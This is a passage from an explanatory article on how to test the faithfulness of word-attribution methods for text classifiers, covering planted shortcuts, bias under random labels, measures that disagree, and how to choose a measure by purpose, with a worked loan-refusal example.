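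With this control, random scores came last for sufficiency on the film reviews, as they should. For comprehensiveness, however, they still beat five of the eight attribution methods. With another language model, Mistral, random scores averaged 0.499 for comprehensiveness over five datasets, and the real methods ranged from 0.490 to 0.520. Either the methods identify very little of what drives this model's decisions, or the test can't detect what they identify. The control makes the comparison between methods fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that texts with zeroed vectors may still differ from natural ones.

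### Tests with a known answer

One can avoid deletion by building a test in which the right answer is known beforehand. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Schütze and Roth, 2018) joins fragments of documents from different classes into hybrid documents and has a network classify them. If the network assigns the class "hockey" to a mixture of posts about hockey and medicine, the highest-scored word should come from a hockey post. The test needs no human annotation, because the original documents are already labeled.

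Poerner and colleagues compared explanation methods on recurrent and convolutional networks. LRP, DeepLIFT and LIMSSE did best. LIMSSE, their variant of LIME, runs the classifier on continuous pieces of the text instead of random sets of words.

A correct answer on a hybrid document is fairly weak evidence of faithfulness, since a program could pick a typical hockey word without examining the network. A faithful explanation can also fail the test, because a medical post may contain a word such as "goal" that raised the hockey score. The test is better at detecting methods whose scores don't depend on the class, such as raw attention weights.

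Explanation methods are less likely to pass a test by accident when it uses planted shortcuts. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted special tokens into some of the training texts so that the tokens determined the label. They trained a classifier on these data, checked that it had learned to use the shortcut, and then tested whether each explanation method ranked the planted tokens highest. A dictionary of sentiment words would fail this test, because the tokens have no meaning outside the experiment. In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens appearing together, or on their order.

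Some popular versions of the explanation methods did poorly even with a single planted token. A simple method that scores each word by the length of its gradient vector did remarkably well on BERT. It can find a shortcut but can't show which class the shortcut supports, because a length is never negative. The results also differed between BERT and an LSTM, so a method that works for one kind of network may not suit another.

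Delaunay's code words, described earlier, are also planted shortcuts, but the rule is in the instruction rather than in the training data. This makes the test quick to set up, but it also requires checking that the model follows the rule, because an explanation shouldn't include a code word that the model ignored. The smallest model followed the rules in only 34% of cases, and the larger ones in 88% to 97%. Delaunay scored the explanations only on cases where the model had followed the rule.

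These cases also allow a check on comprehensiveness, since one can compare it with the share of code words that each method found.

| Code words that trigger the label | Found: leave-one-out | Found: LIME | Found: KernelSHAP | Compr.: leave-one-out | Compr.: LIME | Compr.: KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.731 |
| Either of two | 71% | 89% | 100% | 0.464 | 0.620 | 0.722 |
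| Any of three | 64% | 57% | 100% | 0.444 | 0.440 | 0.618 |
| Two together | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0.685 | 0.684 | 0.684 |

The methods' comprehensiveness scores differ when some methods miss code words, but are nearly the same when all of them find the words. This suggests that the measure works, at least when a few words completely determine the label.

Under a symmetrical rule, both code words get the same score whether either one is enough or both are required, so single-word scores can't distinguish these cases, even when their results in this table are perfect. Delaunay therefore also tested interaction scores for pairs of words. When either of two words was enough, interactions calculated from logits identified the right pair and the right kind of rule in all 28 cases, compared with 82% for interactions calculated from probabilities. With three interchangeable words, the figures were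 89% for logits and 57% for probabilities. When two words were required together, probabilities did slightly better.

KernelSHAP and LIME perform much more similarly on natural text. Under the three-word rule, KernelSHAP found all the code words while LIME missed more than a third of them, but on the sentence pairs their comprehensiveness scores were 0.658 and 0.663, respectively. The planted rules exaggerate a weakness of LIME that matters only when a text contains several interchangeable pieces of evidence.

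Failing this test probably predicts how a method will handle other evidence better than passing it does. If a method overlooks a token that determines the label by itself, there is little reason to trust it to find weaker evidence. But a method that finds such a token could still miss evidence spread over twenty ordinary words. The test is most useful to a developer who fears a particular kind of shortcut, such as the news agency's name in the basketball article. The developer can plant a similar shortcut in a copy of the training data, train the same kind of classifier on that copy, and choose a method that finds the shortcut.

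Human annotations of natural text cannot substitute for a known answer. On the sentence pairs, people had highlighted 59% of leave-one-out's top words and 57% of KernelSHAP's. But KernelSHAP scored higher on comprehensiveness, 0.658 to 0.591, so the method that agreed better with people chose words that mattered less to the model.

### Scores when there is nothing to find

Planted shortcuts test whether a method finds strong evidence. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) examined what attribution methods do when there is no evidence. They gave random labels to sequences of 20 tokens and fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same type, to predict the labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another contained different punctuation marks in random order, and a third mixed "table", "the" and full stops. No word or position gave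 any information about the label, and the classifiers performed at chance.

For each test sequence, Kamp and colleagues recorded only the token with the highest score. Without bias, these top tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the kinds of token. They measured the difference from an even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows part of their results, combined over ten training runs per model.

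| Method | Position bias (full stops and commas): BERT | Position bias: ModernBERT | Token bias (varied punctuation): BERT | Token bias: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A version of SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
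| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The plain gradient was the most biased method in all four columns. On the full stops and commas in ModernBERT, it strongly favoured the first position, while integrated gradients spread the top tokens more evenly over the positions but favoured full stops over commas. On average across the three datasets, ModernBERT had no more position bias than BERT, but it had more bias towards particular tokens.

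Some of this bias may come from the classifiers. A network trained on random labels can still respond slightly more to the first token of its input, and an explanation that picks this token would be faithful. But the methods gave different results for the same networks, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods.

The plain gradient's poor result here doesn't necessarily contradict its success with planted shortcuts. A token that determines the label can produce a large enough gradient to outweigh a preference for the first position. In a text with weak evidence, the preference may decide which word comes first in the list. (The two studies may also have converted each word's gradient into a single number in different ways.)

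Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the bias. On the varied punctuation, Kamp and colleagues found values between −0.07 and 0.01 for all six methods. They conclude that these measures can't detect biased attributions in a model that has failed to learn its task, but could help to detect such a model. The low values were in a way correct, because no single token had much effect on the output. An attribution method always ranks one word highest, even when none matters. If a list's comprehensiveness is close to zero, its top item may therefore reflect only the method's bias, although redundant evidence can also produce a value near zero.

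Kamp and colleagues then repeated the test with real sentences. They trained the models to recognise texts about causes and effects, and the F1 scores were above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, which appeared in all six possible orders, so the most important sentence should have been first, second and third equally often. BERT's top words came slightly too often from the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. ModernBERT's bias was mostly smaller. This suggests that bias is smaller when the evidence is strong, though bias across three sentences isn't directly comparable with bias across 20 tokens.

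The method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. In the experiments with random labels, this was true for position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and for token bias in four of the six. So when attribution methods disagree, as they often do, a list unlike all the others deserves more suspicion. Agreement is weaker evidence, because closely related methods can share a bias.

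A developer can look for such preferences in an existing classifier by collecting the top word from a few hundred explanations. If the first word of the text or a full stop appears suspiciously often, the developer can train the same classifier on shuffled labels and compare the explanations. A preference that remains after shuffling can't reflect anything the classifier learned about the real labels.

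### When the measures disagree

Even without bias or broken texts, a developer can get different answers about the same list. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, which checks the scores themselves. Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs. If each test removes one of four words, it is

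$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{(\phi_1 - d_1)^2 + (\phi_2 - d_2)^2 + (\phi_3 - d_3)^2 + (\phi_4 - d_4)^2}{4}$$

where $\phi_j$ is the attribution score of word $j$ and $d_j$ is the drop in the model's output without that word. Lower values are better.

In their example, four features, which we can think of as the words A, B, C and D, can each be present or absent. The full text has an output of 20, and dividing all the numbers by 20 would turn the outputs into probabilities. Removing A lowers the output by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. When only two words are present, the output is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D.

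Three explanations give these words different scores. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the top two words of each explanation.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

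Each measure ranks a different explanation best. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 are exactly the drops caused by removing each word, so their infidelity is zero. But A and B alone have an output of only 1, which gives this explanation the worst sufficiency. Keeping only B and C gives the highest output, 7. Deleting C and D lowers the output most, because it leaves only A and B. Any two of the measures rank some pair of explanations in the table in opposite orders.

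The example depends on strong interactions between the words. If the listed words did not interact with the rest of the text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would always add up to the output for the full text minus the output for an empty one. In the example, that sum would be 20 for every explanation, but the actual sums are 33, 28 and 33. With a fixed sum, a higher comprehensiveness would mean a lower sufficiency, so both measures would rank the explanations the same way. If the measures rank two lists differently, the developer has therefore probably found an interaction, provided that the measurements use logits and broken text isn't the cause.

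The proof doesn't show how common such reversals are, but they do occur with real models. On the sentence pairs, Delaunay found that leave-one-out had slightly better sufficiency than LIME, 0.277 against 0.289, but clearly worse comprehensiveness, 0.591 against 0.663. Huang and Chan proposed a new attribution method, Grad-ELLM, together with their corrected measures. Its average comprehensiveness was the highest of nine methods for both Llama and Mistral, but it was only seventh for sufficiency. For Llama, the first place depends on one dataset with unusually large values. Without this dataset, Grad-ELLM's average would be 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for raw attention weights.

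### Choosing a measure by the claim and the use

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a measure can test an explanation only after someone has decided what the explanation claims, and a list of words doesn't settle this. "Did n't work, a bad product" could mean that the label depended on these phrases, or that they were enough to produce it. If the phrases have scores, the list could also mean that the scores predict how the output will change. Shanklin and colleagues therefore disagree that the measures conflict because some are wrong or because they measure the same thing imprecisely.

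One framework defines a measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in favour of the explanation, and how to combine the results. These choices can reproduce eight existing measures. Infidelity and a related measure test whether scores correspond to changes in the output. Comprehensiveness and similar measures test whether the output depends on the listed features. Sufficiency and similar measures test whether the listed features support the output, or whether changes to everything else leave it unchanged. The framework covers only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs, so it excludes measures that retrain the model. It also can't test whether a list of internal activations describes the right computation.

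The intended use helps decide which claim to test. Shanklin and colleagues work through the example of loan refusals in the United States, using a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure calculates Shapley values for the difference between the refused applicant and a reference applicant who was approved, and reports the factors with the largest values as the principal reasons for the refusal.

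Choosing the reference is easier. A refusal notice explains why the bank refused the application instead of approving it, and should help the applicant qualify in future. Both purposes favour a reference just above the approval standard. The bank's procedure permits this, but its published example uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

Interactions are harder to resolve. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the logit for refusal by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5, independently of everything else. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, so the credit history and the credit use get 2 each. A notice giving the two largest reasons would name the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the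 logit by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If that figure was a mistake in the applicant's file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking the factors by what happens when each one changes alone would solve this case but fail in another. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and conclude that whoever uses the Shapley ranking has to justify it. Their proposal narrows the choice of measure but doesn't always decide it, and someone who wants a favourable result could still pick a convenient purpose afterwards. Stating the claim and the measure before running the test would make this harder.

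The same reasoning applies to ngrams. A moderator who has to quote the part of a post that justifies its removal needs an extract that is enough by itself, so sufficiency is the natural test. The post's author may want to know what to edit, in which case deleting the listed phrases should change the label. A list that names only one of two equally offensive phrases fails this test, even if its sufficiency is perfect. A developer who suspects that a news agency's name caused a mistake can test this directly by deleting just that name, then repeat the deletion on similar articles to see how often it changes the label.
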